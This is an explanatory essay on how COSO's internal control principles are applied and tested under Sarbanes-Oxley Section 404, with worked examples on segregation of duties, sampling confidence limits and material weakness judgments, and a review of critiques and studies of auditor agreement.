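The five components remained the criteria for effectiveness. However, COSO stated that a company that does not meet a principle has a control deficiency, whose severity management must then evaluate. An evaluator who thought a company's risk assessment was weak could now name the principle the company had not met, as users of Canada's CoCo criteria could already do.

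COSO supplemented each principle with attributes, approaches and examples. *Attributes* are characteristics COSO generally expected to find, although a company might apply a principle without having every one. *Approaches* are ways smaller companies can apply the principle. *Examples* describe what particular companies did, and most come from real businesses. In one, a car dealership dismissed any salesperson who sold the fewest cars two months in a row, so staff invented sales or recorded them in a later month. The general manager then began reviewing every sale from the first and last five days of each month.

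COSO also ruled out assessing risks only in conversation over lunch. It wrote that a chief executive or chief financial officer cannot perform a process such as risk assessment entirely in their head, without some record of the reasoning.

### One principle, down to a signature

Consider a maker of garden furniture that earns $2 million a year before tax, so that its auditor starts by treating an error of $100,000 as material. Its finance staff are a finance director, an accountant and a clerk. COSO advised companies to give four jobs to different people: authorising transactions, recording them, holding the assets, and reconciling the records. The finance department is one person short. Principle 12 and its layers deal with this problem in increasing detail:

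1. The principle is that a company selects and develops control activities in view of their cost and their potential effectiveness against risks to financial reporting. An auditor could hardly fail anyone on that sentence, since almost every manager can claim to have thought about cost and effectiveness.
2. One of its four attributes is that the company divides duties logically among people or processes. The auditor can now ask who does what, but she still has to decide which overlaps are acceptable.
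3. One of the approaches is for companies that cannot afford to separate duties. Management considers compensating controls, such as regular reviews of reports that are detailed and prompt enough to reveal misstatements.
4. One of the examples is an operator of restaurants and bakeries with only a few office employees. The chief executive and the finance chief both sign every cheque. The person who prepares the cheques and records the payments neither opens the bank statement nor reconciles it with the books.

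The furniture company can copy the bakery. The clerk prepares and records the cheques, the finance director and the chief executive sign them, and the accountant opens the bank statement and reconciles it. The auditor can take 40 paid cheques, look for two signatures on each, compare them with the invoices and delivery notes, and see who prepared each month's reconciliation. A signature doesn't show that the signer checked the payment, so the auditor might also watch the signers deal with a batch of cheques. If the clerk invents a supplier and records the payment, the bank statement and the books will agree, and only an attentive signer will notice. If the clerk forges a cheque and leaves it out of the books, the accountant should find it.

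The control became testable only at the lowest layer, the examples, which COSO did not require any company to follow. COSO warned that the examples were not best practices and might not be enough to meet a principle. A company that pays by bank transfer would need a different control. The auditor therefore tests the control the company has designed and uses the principle to help judge whether the design leaves a gap.

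Now suppose the accountant leaves in September and the clerk reconciles the bank statement for the rest of the year. The company may have failed Principle 12, although COSO's allowance for missing attributes makes that debatable. If it has failed, management must decide whether the deficiency is a material weakness. Suppose the finance director compares the cash balance in the books with the bank's figure every month, but ignores gaps below $30,000 because some cheques take days to clear. The clerk could hide a theft of up to about $30,000, which is not material, but she could hide a material theft if he ignored gaps below $150,000.

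The company divides duties the same way in both cases, so COSO's principle, attribute and approach lead to the same answer. The cases differ in how precise the finance director's check is and how large an error must be to matter, and the guidance doesn't specify either.

### Leitch's objection

Matthew Leitch (2006) argued that all twenty principles had this fault. He compared COSO's account of effectiveness to defining a long piece of string as one of sufficient length. Principle 13, for instance, calls for companies to establish and communicate policies, but COSO did not specify how thoroughly. Leitch concluded that COSO could not have relaxed its requirements for small companies even if it had wanted to, because it had never set a required level.

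He also expected the guidance to increase the work for small companies, which had complained about audit fees. In his view, new guidance almost never reduces audit costs, because auditors add the new items to their existing checklists. He thought managers who were unsure what "information and communication" covered would defer to their auditors and do more than necessary to be safe.

In its letter to the SEC, COSO rejected a "check the box" approach and wrote that a company need not document every attribute of every principle. It suggested that a small business might display its code of conduct on the factory floor instead of collecting a signature from each employee. A calendar entry showing that a manager had followed up on a problem could count as documentation.

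The comparison with string is unfair for payments and stock, where the materiality figure determines what is sufficient, just as a well's depth determines how long its rope must be. Leitch's criticism does hold for Principle 3, which requires management's philosophy and operating style to support effective control, because nobody has an equivalent figure for it.

His prediction about checklists was plausible, although he offered no figures for it. COSO could tell companies that attributes were optional, but it could not stop an auditor from wanting evidence for each one. An auditor who expects a PCAOB inspector to read her file has a reason to cover all twenty principles. COSO's 1992 *Evaluation Tools* had set a precedent. In the earlier IRMI article, Leitch reported that auditors and companies had widely copied its sample tables of controls. He found that such tables repeated some controls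 in different words and hid the absence of others. In 2006 COSO again issued a volume of sample forms, with a warning that nobody should use them without first reading the complete guidance. In 2013 it reduced the list to seventeen principles and made them more binding by requiring companies to meet them.

### The evidence on cost and use

There is little evidence that the guidance saved money. People had pressed COSO's task force to identify "significant cost savings" for smaller businesses. COSO answered that good controls give managers better information and help prevent theft, and that companies could keep the additional cost low, but it gave no estimate. The smallest companies could not have given one either, since they had not yet filed a Section 404 report. In August 2006, a month after COSO released the guidance, the SEC postponed their deadline again.

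Early opinions of the guidance came mostly from interested parties. Compliance Week reported that the Institute of Management Accountants, one of COSO's sponsors, still wanted better guidance on how management should assess its controls. The same publication ran a favourable review by a contributor who disclosed that he had helped write parts of the guidance.

It is also hard to measure how widely companies used the guidance. It did not replace the 1992 framework, so a company that relied on it would still name the framework in its annual report, and investors could not tell whether the company had used the guidance. The best sign that the examples lasted is that COSO updated many of them for the compendium it published with the 2013 framework. This shows that COSO still found them useful, but it is not evidence that they reduced anyone's costs.

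### The SEC's instructions to management

In December 2006, the SEC observed that COSO's framework defines an effective system of control but does not explain how management should evaluate one. Most of the 167 letters the SEC had received that year supported further guidance on evaluation. It issued that guidance in June 2007 and amended its rules so that a company that follows the guidance satisfies the requirement to evaluate its controls, though companies may use other methods.

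Like the auditor, management works backwards from the accounts to the controls that matter and can leave out the rest. In the SEC's example, a single check at the end of the reporting period may be enough to catch a material error in interest expense. If the furniture company owes $5 million at 6 percent all year, its finance director can calculate that interest should be $300,000 and compare this with the books. If that check is precise enough, he does not have to evaluate the smaller controls over each interest payment.

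The amount of evidence needed then depends on how prone the figure is to material error and how likely the control is to fail. A stable automated calculation needs little testing. The furniture company's estimate of future returns needs much more, because the finance director makes it himself and could adjust it to reach a profit target. For such high-risk areas, the SEC expected evidence from direct tests or from monitoring by more objective people.

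For smaller companies, the SEC accepted managers' "daily interaction" with controls as evidence. Managers who directly supervise a control every day may know enough to judge whether it works, provided the company is centralised and few people are involved. They should still consider recording how they know, for instance in memoranda or e-mails. This saves the furniture company from producing files solely for the evaluation, but the finance director, who signs the cheques, would also be judging whether that control works. The SEC noted that people's assessments of their own controls are weaker evidence, but a company with three finance staff may have nobody more objective unless a director or a hired accountant does the work. If the company is exempt from Section 404(b), no auditor will check the result.

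The SEC also settled that the clerk's honesty so far does not excuse the missing accountant, because a material weakness depends on what could go wrong. According to Posner's summary of the 2006 proposal, a compensating control counts only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement. The finance director's check is precise enough if he pursues every gap above $30,000, but not if he ignores gaps of up to $150,000.

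The SEC was more specific than COSO about size as well. COSO declined to define "smaller" by revenue or market value, leaving that to regulators, and Leitch complained that companies could not tell which examples suited them. In its proposal, the SEC presumed that a company was smaller if its market value was about $700 million or less and its revenue about $250 million or less. In its final guidance, it called the two measures useful indicators but said the decision depended on each company's circumstances.

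### Who supplied the testable detail

For controls over transactions, the regulators supplied most of the detail an evaluator needs to reach a verdict. COSO showed what a control might look like at a small company and gave evaluators names for its purposes. The SEC and the PCAOB defined what kind of failure counts, and the SEC told management which controls it could ignore and how much evidence it needed. With only COSO's volumes, the finance director would know that the clerk should not reconcile the bank statement, but not whether he could still call the company's controls effective despite the lapse. With only the SEC's guidance and the 1992 framework, he could work that out. He would have to come up with the second-signature requirement himself, but accountants had required two signatures on cheques long before 2006.

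Auditors of smaller companies received detailed guidance of their own in January 2009, when the PCAOB's staff published the 62-page *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*. It has separate chapters on management override and segregation of duties, two of the problems COSO had set out to solve.

COSO contributed more to the principles that concern people and attitudes. The SEC required management to evaluate whatever general elements its chosen framework calls for, such as the control environment, and suggested using the frameworks and related guidance to do so. On fraud, it quoted COSO's Principle 10 as an example. The SEC set no measure for a sound operating style or sufficient integrity. It expected management to document the reasoning behind its conclusions on these elements. An auditor who disagrees can examine that reasoning but has no figure like the $100,000 that decided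 the case of the bank statement.

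## Deciding whether the seventeen principles are present and functioning

The seventeen principles in COSO's revised framework of May 2013 apply to companies of every size, unlike the twenty it published for smaller companies in 2006. An auditor who reports that controls are effective must now conclude that each principle and each of the five components is "present and functioning".

### What changed in 2013, and what stayed

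COSO kept the core of its definition of internal control, the five components, and the rule that all five must be in place for a system to be effective. It continued to stress management's judgement. When it wrote out the principles left implicit in the 1992 text, it also considered the 2006 list and the changes in business since 1992, according to Deloitte's *COSO enhances its Internal Control — Integrated Framework*.

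| Component | Principles, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Control environment | 1. The organisation shows a commitment to integrity and ethical values. 2. The board is independent of management and oversees internal control. 3. Management sets up structures, reporting lines and authority. 4. The organisation attracts, develops and keeps competent people. 5. It holds people accountable for their control duties. |
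| Risk assessment | 6. The organisation sets objectives clear enough to show what could threaten them. 7. It identifies and analyses those risks. 8. It considers the potential for fraud. 9. It identifies changes that could upset its controls. |
| Control activities | 10. The organisation chooses controls that reduce risks to an acceptable level. 11. It chooses general controls over its technology. 12. It puts controls into effect through policies and procedures. |
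| Information and communication | 13. The organisation obtains and uses good information. 14. It tells its own people what they need to know about internal control. 15. It communicates with outsiders about matters that affect internal control. |
| Monitoring | 16. The organisation evaluates whether the components are present and functioning. 17. It reports deficiencies in time to the people who can correct them. |

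The list no longer has a separate principle on management's philosophy and operating style, the one that best fitted Leitch's complaint about standards that can't be measured. It has new principles on accountability and change.

COSO also renamed its "financial reporting" category "reporting" and widened it to include internal and non-financial reports. A weekly sales forecast for managers now falls within COSO's reporting objectives but remains outside Section 404.

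COSO had given PwC a right of first refusal on updates, and the firm wrote the new text. Officials from the SEC, the PCAOB, the GAO and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation attended all eleven meetings of the advisory council as observers, according to the questions and answers that COSO (2013) issued with the framework. The SEC's staff could therefore have objected to the drafts before publication.

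### The status of points of focus

For each principle, COSO lists points of focus, which are typical characteristics of a company that meets the principle. Protiviti's *The Updated COSO Internal Control Framework*, a guide from a consulting firm, counts 79 of them. Principle 1 has four: leaders set an example, the company writes down its standards of conduct, it checks whether people follow them, and it deals promptly with those who do not.

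COSO does not require management to assess the points of focus separately. Management may decide that some do not suit the company, and may add others. Protiviti describes a company that meets Principle 1 with only three of the four points in place. Its leaders set a good example, check how people behave and correct them, but they have never formally written down their standards. To fail that company, an auditor would have to explain why the lack of a written code meant it had not shown a commitment to integrity.

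Points of focus can still make a principle more definite. Principle 6, on clear objectives, is vague on its own. For external financial reporting, COSO rewrote the principle's points of focus to refer to suitable accounting principles and materiality, two standards that come from outside the framework.

### The move to the new text

COSO kept the 1992 framework available until 15 December 2014, after which it treated both that framework and the 2006 guidance as superseded. COSO believed that companies reporting externally before then should disclose which version they had used. The Center for Audit Quality (2012) had warned that a company might reach different conclusions about the same controls depending on the version it chose.

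COSO could not enforce the date, because the SEC's rules require a suitable framework without specifying an edition. Burns and Herrygers reported in *Challenges and leading practices related to implementing COSO's "Internal Control — Integrated Framework"*, written for Deloitte during the transition, that most companies were moving to the new edition in 2014, some to avoid looking slower than their competitors. A few had decided, after consulting their boards and auditors, to stay with the 1992 text for another year. The companies that moved aimed to compare their controls with the principles and complete a first round of testing by the end of September, which left three months to fix any gaps before the date of the report.

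*Observed effectiveness of the COSO 2013 framework* (Udeh, 2020) compares the number of material weaknesses that auditors reported at early, timely and late adopters. Udeh suggests that the framework's benefit may come from repeatedly finding and repairing deficiencies. This count is an awkward measure of that benefit because it rises both when controls get worse and when auditors look harder.

### Mapping controls to principles

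COSO does not prescribe an assessment procedure, but its requirements suggest an order for the steps. Management goes through them first, and the auditor then reaches her own conclusion.

A hypothetical distributor of dental supplies ships $600,000 of goods on each of 250 working days, or $150 million a year. It earns $12 million before tax, so its auditor starts by treating an error of $600,000 as material. Management first lists the company's controls and matches them to the principles they support.

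| Control at the distributor | Principles it supports |
|---|---|
| Each morning the billing supervisor compares the previous day's shipments with the invoices and follows up every difference | 10, 12 |
| Only two people can alter the invoicing program, and a manager approves each change | 11 |
| The heads of finance, sales and the warehouse meet every quarter to discuss new products, systems and staff | 7, 9 |
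| Sales managers lose their bonus on any sale that they record early | 1, 5 |
| The controller checks the delivery terms of all large orders in the last five days of each quarter | 10 |
| The controller meets the audit committee four times a year without the chief executive | 2, 17 |

COSO lets management choose the controls, but management has to obtain "persuasive evidence" that each principle is present and functioning. One control may support several principles, and a principle may need several controls. No control in the table supports Principle 4, on competent staff, so management has to find one that does or record a deficiency.

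COSO presumes that all seventeen principles are relevant and expects exceptions to be rare. Management can leave out a principle only if it is irrelevant to the company, and must explain how that principle's component could work without it. A company that hardly uses computers might try this argument for Principle 11, which covers general controls over technology, but a distributor with an invoicing program could not.

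After matching its controls with the principles in a table, a company still needs to examine how each control is designed and whether anyone can test it. In Burns and Herrygers's experience, companies found most of their gaps during this examination.

### Judging the design

"Present" means that the control system's design and implementation include the principle. To judge the supervisor's daily comparison, the auditor asks which errors could get past it even if she did it perfectly every day. If both her lists come from the invoicing program, an order that never entered the program will be missing from both, and the lists will agree. The comparison can catch this error only if the list of shipments comes from another source, such as the scanners at the warehouse door. This also bears on Principle 13, because the control depends on the quality of the information it uses.

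A later check may not make up for a bad design. Suppose the controller compares each month's sales with a budget of $12.5 million. In one month the company ships goods worth $13.1 million but fails to invoice $600,000 of them. Recorded sales match the budget exactly, so the controller has no reason to investigate. Burns and Herrygers point out that comparisons with budgets may miss an error that causes no variance. They thought managers might be relying too heavily on such reviews.

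### Testing the operation: 25 clean days

"Functioning" means that the principle continues to exist in the operation of the system. For the daily comparison, the auditor can pick days at random and look for the two lists, the supervisor's notes on each difference, and the corrected invoices. Suppose she picks 25 days and finds that the supervisor did the comparison properly on all of them.

The auditor can now work out how often the supervisor could have missed a day without the sample showing it. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that 25 random days are all clean is (1 − *p*) to the 25th power. At a failure rate of 8.8 percent, that chance falls to 10 percent:

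(1 − 0.088)^25 ≈ 0.10

The auditor can therefore be 90 percent confident that the control fails less than about 9 percent of the time. This means that if she set an upper limit this way at many companies, the true failure rate would be above the limit at no more than one in ten of them.

With 60 clean days, the limit is the rate at which (1 − *p*) to the 60th power equals 0.10, which is about 4 percent. If one of 25 days is an exception, she has to count two ways of getting a result at least that good, no exceptions or exactly one:

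(1 − *p*)^25 + 25*p*(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.10

The solution is about 15 percent. One missed day raises the limit by about two thirds, although the failure rate in the sample is only 4 percent.

The distributor can translate these limits into money. Suppose the supervisor usually finds $4,000 of goods a day that the program failed to invoice.

| Days tested | Exceptions | Failure rate is below (90% confidence) | Missed days a year at that rate | Goods left uninvoiced |
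|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 8.8% | 22 | $88,000 |
| 60 | 0 | 3.8% | 9 or 10 | $38,000 |
| 25 | 1 | 14.7% | 37 | $147,000 |
| 60 | 1 | 6.3% | 16 | $63,000 |

(The formulas treat the year as if it had no end. With only 250 working days, the exact limit for 25 clean tests is slightly lower, at 8 percent.)

All four amounts are far below $600,000, so on ordinary days the auditor could accept even the worst of these results. If the invoicing program breaks down completely, however, a single day's shipments are enough to cause a material error, and the supervisor's comparison may be the only control that would catch it. If the program breaks down about once a year and the supervisor misses up to 9 percent of days, the chance of both happening on the same day is up to 9 percent a year. The PCAOB's definition of a material weakness refers to a "reasonable possibility" and gives no percentage,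 so the auditor still has to decide whether the control is reliable enough.

The auditor also has to find out why an exception happened. If the supervisor was on holiday and nobody covered for her, the auditor can count the missed days instead of using the 15 percent limit for that cause. Ten missed days would leave about $40,000 uninvoiced. If the supervisor signed the list that day without comparing anything, the finding is worse than the arithmetic implies, because the auditor has reason to doubt the other 24 signatures too.

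### Major deficiencies, and why one is enough

COSO defines an internal control deficiency as a shortcoming that makes a company less likely to achieve its objectives. A major deficiency is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that severely reduces that likelihood. A principle can be present and functioning despite lesser deficiencies. If it has a major deficiency, neither the principle nor its component is present and functioning, and management cannot call the system effective.

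In one of COSO's scenarios, a company has major deficiencies in Principles 1 and 5. Principles 2 and 3 have lesser deficiencies, which other controls compensate for, and Principle 4 has none. Management concludes that the control environment is not present and functioning, so the whole system is ineffective. In another example, the only deficiency is a lesser one in Principle 4, and the control environment is judged present and functioning.

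The 1992 text let strong controls in one component make up for weak ones in another. COSO now holds that the good condition of other principles cannot offset a major deficiency in one, because each principle has a significant bearing on whether its component works, and a system needs all five components. This argument is strongest where one step depends on another. If nobody at the distributor has thought about how managers might falsify sales, nobody will have designed a control against it, however carefully staff carry out the controls they do have.

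Although one principle cannot make up for another, the controls listed under one can be evidence for another. Suppose the distributor's annual fraud review covers theft from the warehouse and false expense claims but not false sales. Burns and Herrygers describe this as a common imbalance, and they put theft of inventory and false expenses at only about 3 to 4 percent of the material frauds actually identified. Principle 8 looks weak, but COSO lets management consider controls that it first matched with other principles, and uses Principle 8 as its example. The distributor's managers lose their bonus on sales that they record early, and the controller checks large orders at the end of each quarter. If these controls work, management may conclude that the company does consider fraud in practice and that Principle 8 is present and functioning, with a deficiency in the formal review.

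### Whose measure of severity?

COSO defines a failed principle circularly. A principle fails if it has a major deficiency, and a major deficiency exists if management determines that a principle is not present or functioning. Evaluators therefore need another measure of severity. For companies that report to the SEC, COSO tells management to use only the SEC's classification of deficiencies. If a deficiency is a material weakness, the controls are also ineffective under COSO's criteria. If it is not, the company can still have effective controls over financial reporting.

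Burns and Herrygers start from the principles. They write that when one or more of the seventeen is not present and functioning, a major deficiency exists, and that this "equates to a material weakness". The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the distributor has no fraud review, but the auditor cannot think of a material fraud that its other controls would let through. If she judges Principle 8 on its wording, it fails and the company has a material weakness. If she starts from the SEC's definition, she finds no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement, so there is no material weakness and Principle 8 must have passed.

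COSO says to use only the regulator's classification, which favours starting from the SEC's definition. It also says that lacking the controls a principle needs is a deficiency, but leaves the severity to judgement. On this reading, a principle fails in a Section 404 audit only if its weakness could let a material error through. Burns and Herrygers's reading is easier to apply to the principles about people, where an auditor can seldom trace a weakness to a particular error. Burns sat on COSO's advisory council, so her article is some evidence of how people close to the project understood it.

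### Judging the components together

After judging each component, management decides whether the five operate together. Under COSO, management can conclude that they do if all five are present and functioning and their combined deficiencies do not amount to a major deficiency.

Suppose the distributor replaced its warehouse scanners in August. Nobody discussed the change at the quarterly meeting, which is a deficiency under Principle 9. A temporary employee with no training took over the daily comparison in September (Principle 4). Warehouse staff noticed that their totals no longer matched the invoices but did not tell the finance department (Principle 17). Any one of these lapses alone would probably have done little harm, because the rest of the system would have caught the errors. Together they left nobody looking for uninvoiced goods, and the total could pass $600,000 by December.

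The result of this step can change the results of earlier ones. In a COSO scenario about a company's product quality, management finds a major deficiency only when it considers the components together. Management would then normally go back, reclassify the underlying deficiency as major, and record that the principle and component it affects have failed. At the distributor, the root cause is probably that the new scanners were never discussed at the meeting, so management would change its conclusions on Principle 9 and risk assessment.

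Management reports that the company's controls over financial reporting are effective if no deficiency, alone or in combination with others, is a material weakness on the last day of the fiscal year.

### Principle 1, which has no population

The auditor could test the daily comparison because it happens 250 times a year and leaves a record each time. Integrity has no such list of occasions, though she can sample related evidence, such as the signatures of the distributor's 400 employees on its code of conduct. If she checks 25 employees and all have signed, she can be 90 percent confident that fewer than about 9 percent have not, but this doesn't show that employees act with integrity. Burns and Herrygers point out that many people considered Enron's code of conduct world-class at the time of its fraud.

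She can use the four points of focus to decide where to look for better evidence, although she does not have to find all four:

- To see what example the leaders set, she reads board minutes and the chief executive's messages to staff, especially those near the end of a quarter. She interviews people at several levels separately and compares their accounts.
- She reads the code to see whether it covers accounting as well as gifts and harassment, and asks sales staff what they would do if a manager told them to record a sale early.
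- She examines how the company checks behaviour, for instance through a confidential reporting line, staff surveys and interviews with people who resign. A reporting line with no calls in three years may mean that nothing is wrong, or that nobody trusts it.
- She looks at what happened to people who broke the rules, and whether the company treated a senior manager as it would have treated a clerk.

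The disciplinary record is often the most useful of these, because it shows what the company did when honesty was against its interests. Suppose a regional sales director had the warehouse ship $900,000 of goods in March that customers had ordered for April, so his region would reach its quarterly target. The controller noticed and moved the sales to April before the company published its accounts, so there was no misstatement.

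In one version, the chief executive cancels the director's bonus, reports the matter to the audit committee and tells the sales managers what happened and why. The incident is evidence for Principle 1. In another version, he pays the bonus, criticises the controller in front of her colleagues for being inflexible, and does not tell the audit committee. The code, the 400 signatures and the correct accounts are the same in both versions, but in the second the sales managers have learned that they can ship early, and the controller has learned that objecting may damage her career. The next $900,000 may stay in the accounts, which would be a material error in revenue.

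The auditor should be slow to conclude from one bad meeting that the principle is not present and functioning. COSO uses "the organization" to mean the board, management and other personnel collectively, so the chief executive's conduct alone does not decide the matter. If the controller reports the incident to the audit committee, and the committee recovers the chief executive's bonus and reprimands him, the auditor has evidence that the organization will correct its own leader. If the committee hears about the incident and does nothing, the auditor has much stronger grounds to report a material weakness, even if nobody has found an error in the accounts.

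The auditor cannot attach a confidence level to that conclusion. Burns and Herrygers accept that controls of this kind usually relate only indirectly to the financial statements, and that evaluating them is more qualitative. But she can write down her evidence and reasoning so that another auditor could follow the steps from the cancelled or paid bonus to her conclusion.

The principles that are hardest to test may also matter most. Marks (2013), in *SOX*, drawing on more than fifteen years as a chief audit executive, argued that companies and auditors spend most of their time testing detailed controls, where they find very few material weaknesses. When they do find something important there, he wrote, the root cause is typically in the control environment, specifically the competence of the staff. He gave no figures, and the pattern may partly result from how auditors test, since those who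 rarely test the control environment directly will learn about its failings mainly from the errors that follow.

### The dispute over the drafts

COSO accepted comments on the draft framework from 19 December 2011 to 31 March 2012. According to the framework, COSO received 96 letters containing more than 1,000 comments (its questions and answers give 97 letters). Some commenters wanted more detail about how to judge a principle, while others feared that companies and auditors would turn the detail into a checklist.

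COSO had written that a principle that is present and functioning operates within a "range of acceptability", without explaining how to determine the limits of that range. The Center for Audit Quality objected that users would apply the idea in different ways and reach inconsistent conclusions, and it asked for a clearer explanation and examples. The AICPA similarly asked COSO to connect the range with reasonable assurance and with reducing risk to an acceptable level, according to *AICPA seeks some changes to COSO's updated framework proposal* (Journal of Accountancy, 2012).

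Both critics had ties to COSO. The AICPA sponsors COSO, and the Center for Audit Quality is affiliated with the AICPA. The chairman of the Center's governing board was also the chairman of PwC, whose staff had written the draft, although the Center stated that its letter did not necessarily represent the views of any firm. The two letters count against the suspicion that auditors prefer loose criteria. Auditors who have to defend their verdicts to PCAOB inspectors also have a reason to want clear criteria. But the critics asked for explanation and examples, neither of which would have set a limit that an auditor could violate.

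COSO did not set a limit. The framework explains that a principle can be present and functioning without the company striving for the highest level of performance, and that management balances costs against benefits. Protiviti's guide to the final text still uses the phrase "range of acceptability" but does not define where the range ends. Suppose that three of the distributor's ten finance staff have not completed the company's accounting training. The framework does not settle whether that is acceptable under Principle 4. Management has to judge how severe the deficiency is, which for the published accounts means asking whether those three could let through an error of $600,000.

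The fear of a checklist concerned the characteristics listed under each principle, which the draft called "attributes". The draft presumed that these were in place, so a company without one might have had to justify its absence. COSO renamed them "points of focus" to make them look less like requirements. It also dropped the presumption and the need to assess each point separately, and moved the discussion of the points out of the chapter on effectiveness. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Applying the principles* (2012), COSO's chairman, David Landsittel, explained that companies do not have to fulfil every point.

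In January 2013, after the revised draft had appeared, Marks wrote that it was still unclear about the role of judgement relative to the presence of defined principles, and that the supplementary documents were "entirely checklist-based". He wanted companies to start from the risks to their accounts and choose controls to match, as the SEC and the PCAOB already expected. COSO kept the principles mandatory but also referred companies to the regulators' measure of severity. A company reporting under Section 404 can therefore start from its risks, as Marks wanted, but must still account for all seventeen principles.

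COSO's draft framework used the SEC's three classes of deficiency for financial reporting and "major" and "minor" non-conformities for everything else. The Center for Audit Quality complained that two classes of non-conformity were too few to reflect the variety of failures, and that copying American rules could make the framework obsolete when the rules changed. COSO removed both sets of terms and deferred to regulators' requirements, but its own scheme still has only two levels, deficiencies and major deficiencies. The Center also objected that the draft seemed to treat an internal audit department as necessary and asked for outside directors that small companies might not be able to recruit. COSO added an appendix on how small organisations can apply the framework.

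The federation of European accountants, FEE (2012), asked COSO to bring user groups and more countries onto its board, consult on every volume and publish a response to the comments. COSO released its illustrative tools for comment in September 2012 and described in an appendix how it had dealt with the main objections. The board that approved the final text still consisted of a chairman and representatives of the five sponsors.

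In 2014, a year after COSO removed the presumption about attributes, Burns and Herrygers warned that some companies might still resort to a checklist to comply with the new framework.

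## Judging whether two auditors would reach the same answer

Two auditors can work through the same seventeen principles and still disagree about whether a company's controls are effective. The SEC accepted COSO's framework in 2003 on the condition that it permits reasonably consistent measurements, but it did not test whether auditors who use the framework agree with each other. Two years later Tim Leech, a consultant, and Parveen Gupta, an accounting professor, told the agency that they would not. (Leech is a different person from Matthew Leitch, who compared COSO's principles to a piece of string.)

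### The charge

Leech and Gupta (2005) sent their letter on 1 April 2005, soon after the first large companies had reported under Section 404. They supported the law, which they thought had made executives and boards look hard at their companies' financial reporting, but they objected to how the SEC and the PCAOB had implemented it.

The rules require a yes-or-no verdict on whether each company's controls are effective. Leech and Gupta argued that such a verdict is defensible only if the criteria are objective enough for another competent person to reach it too, and they did not think COSO's 1992 framework met that standard. In their view, similarly trained managers and auditors, working independently from the same facts, "will not consistently reach the same conclusion".

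Leech and Gupta also thought that vague criteria give the auditor too much power. A finance director who disagrees with his auditor can't point to a text that proves her wrong, and he risks an adverse opinion if he persists, so he installs the controls she asks for. The auditor worries about PCAOB inspectors and lawsuits, and she can pass the cost of extra work to the client. One of their clients complained that "my auditors are printing money on my paper".

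The letter is weaker on evidence. Leech and Gupta believed that someone could prove their claim empirically, but they did not report an experiment. They quoted comments from a NASDAQ survey, including one that each audit firm had its own definitions. They also mentioned their own "field tests" but gave no figures. Those tests were about grading deficiencies, which required auditors to decide whether a possible error was "more than inconsequential" and its likelihood "more than remote". Both phrases come from the PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2, so the tests are better evidence about that standard than about COSO.

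Gupta and Leech repeated the charge in "The Trouble with COSO", a 2006 article in CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Gupta compared COSO's framework to a guide to healthy living, which is useful to a heart patient but less useful than his cholesterol count. Leech compared it to a grammar book, which does not tell a teacher whether a ten-year-old's essay should pass.

The article also reports that the Institute of Management Accountants, one of COSO's five sponsors, had planned a conference for December 2005 to preview a rival framework developed with Leech's employer, Paisley Consulting. Attendees withdrew when they heard about the preview. According to one unnamed source, regulators stayed away to avoid seeming to endorse an alternative, and the institute cancelled the event. COSO's chairman, Larry Rittenberg, said he had advised a delay and thought people should work within COSO's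 structure. Leech's commercial interest in the alternative is a reason to want better evidence from him, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

Leech (2010) claimed in the subtitle of *SOX 404 & Dangers of Control Frameworks* that if COSO's 1992 framework were a car, its maker would have to recall it. Two years later, when COSO was consulting on its revision, he made a further argument, reported by Compliance Week. A group of eight American and European regulators had studied the financial firms caught up in the 2008 crisis and found breached risk limits, pay schemes that undermined control, poor systems for measuring risk, and cultures that rewarded risk-takers. Leech pointed out that the chief executives and finance chiefs of virtually all these firms had certified that their controls over financial reporting were effective.

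That argument does not show that the certificates were wrong, because a bank can take reckless risks and account for them correctly, just as a factory can have a disastrous fire and still have effective ICFR. The certificates would be wrong only if the firms' controls could have let material errors into their accounts, for instance through careless valuation of mortgage securities. Leech had good grounds to say that the certificates covered too little, but that is an objection to the scope of Section 404 and does not show whether two auditors would have agreed about the same bank.

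### Was COSO ever meant as a benchmark?

One of the two stated purposes of COSO's 1992 framework was to give companies a standard for assessing their control systems. This contradicts another claim by Leech and Gupta, that COSO never designed the framework as a benchmark for managers to assess and report on their controls.

COSO expected evaluators to reach what it called a subjective judgement. In 1992 few companies had to publish that judgement, so a disagreement between two evaluators seldom mattered much. Ten years later, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act attached legal consequences to the same judgement.

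The framework had also rarely been used as criteria for auditing controls. Leech and Gupta, who had worked with hundreds of companies, recalled that before 2002 very few internal auditors reported to directors on how their company measured up to COSO's criteria, and very few external auditors mentioned the five components in their letters to management. According to the article in CFO, most companies ignored the framework until Congress acted.

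Once they had to choose, many managers used COSO together with other texts. In a poll the magazine ran in January 2006, 82 percent of respondents said they used COSO, 33 percent used COBIT, a model for governing information technology, and 28 percent used Auditing Standard No. 2. Respondents could give more than one answer, and three-quarters used something in addition to COSO or instead of it. If two companies reach different verdicts under COSO, the other texts they used may therefore be the reason.

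### What the experiments measured

Researchers were measuring how closely auditors agree about controls well before COSO existed. Ashton (1974), in *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments*, gave auditors descriptions of the payroll controls at an imaginary manufacturer. Each description consisted of yes-or-no answers to six questions, some of them about whether the company gave conflicting duties to different people. Ashton varied the answers to produce 32 cases and asked each auditor to rate the strength of the controls in every case.

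The average correlation between two auditors' ratings was about 0.70, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. The answers to the two questions about separating duties accounted for about half of the variation in an auditor's ratings, so the auditors agreed largely because they relied on the same two answers. Ashton and Kramer repeated the experiment with 30 students in 1980 and found a correlation of 0.66, so professional experience seems to have added little to agreement on a task this simple.

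Agreement fell when the task became more realistic. Reckers and Taylor (1979) replaced the six questions with 36 from an audit firm's own questionnaire and asked 30 auditors to rate five cases on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. The average correlation between auditors was only 0.16. This was probably partly because all five companies had middling controls, and ratings of similar cases correlate poorly even when the raters are close to each other. But agreement matters most for companies with middling controls, since nearly anyone can recognise a very good system or a very bad one.

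Joyce (1976) asked 35 auditors how many hours they would spend on various audit tasks after reading about a tyre wholesaler's controls over customers' debts, and found a correlation of 0.37 between their answers. His result reflects both how auditors judged the controls and how they responded to them. Gaumnitz and colleagues (1982) asked for a rating of the controls as well as the hours, and their auditors agreed more closely on both than Joyce's had on hours.

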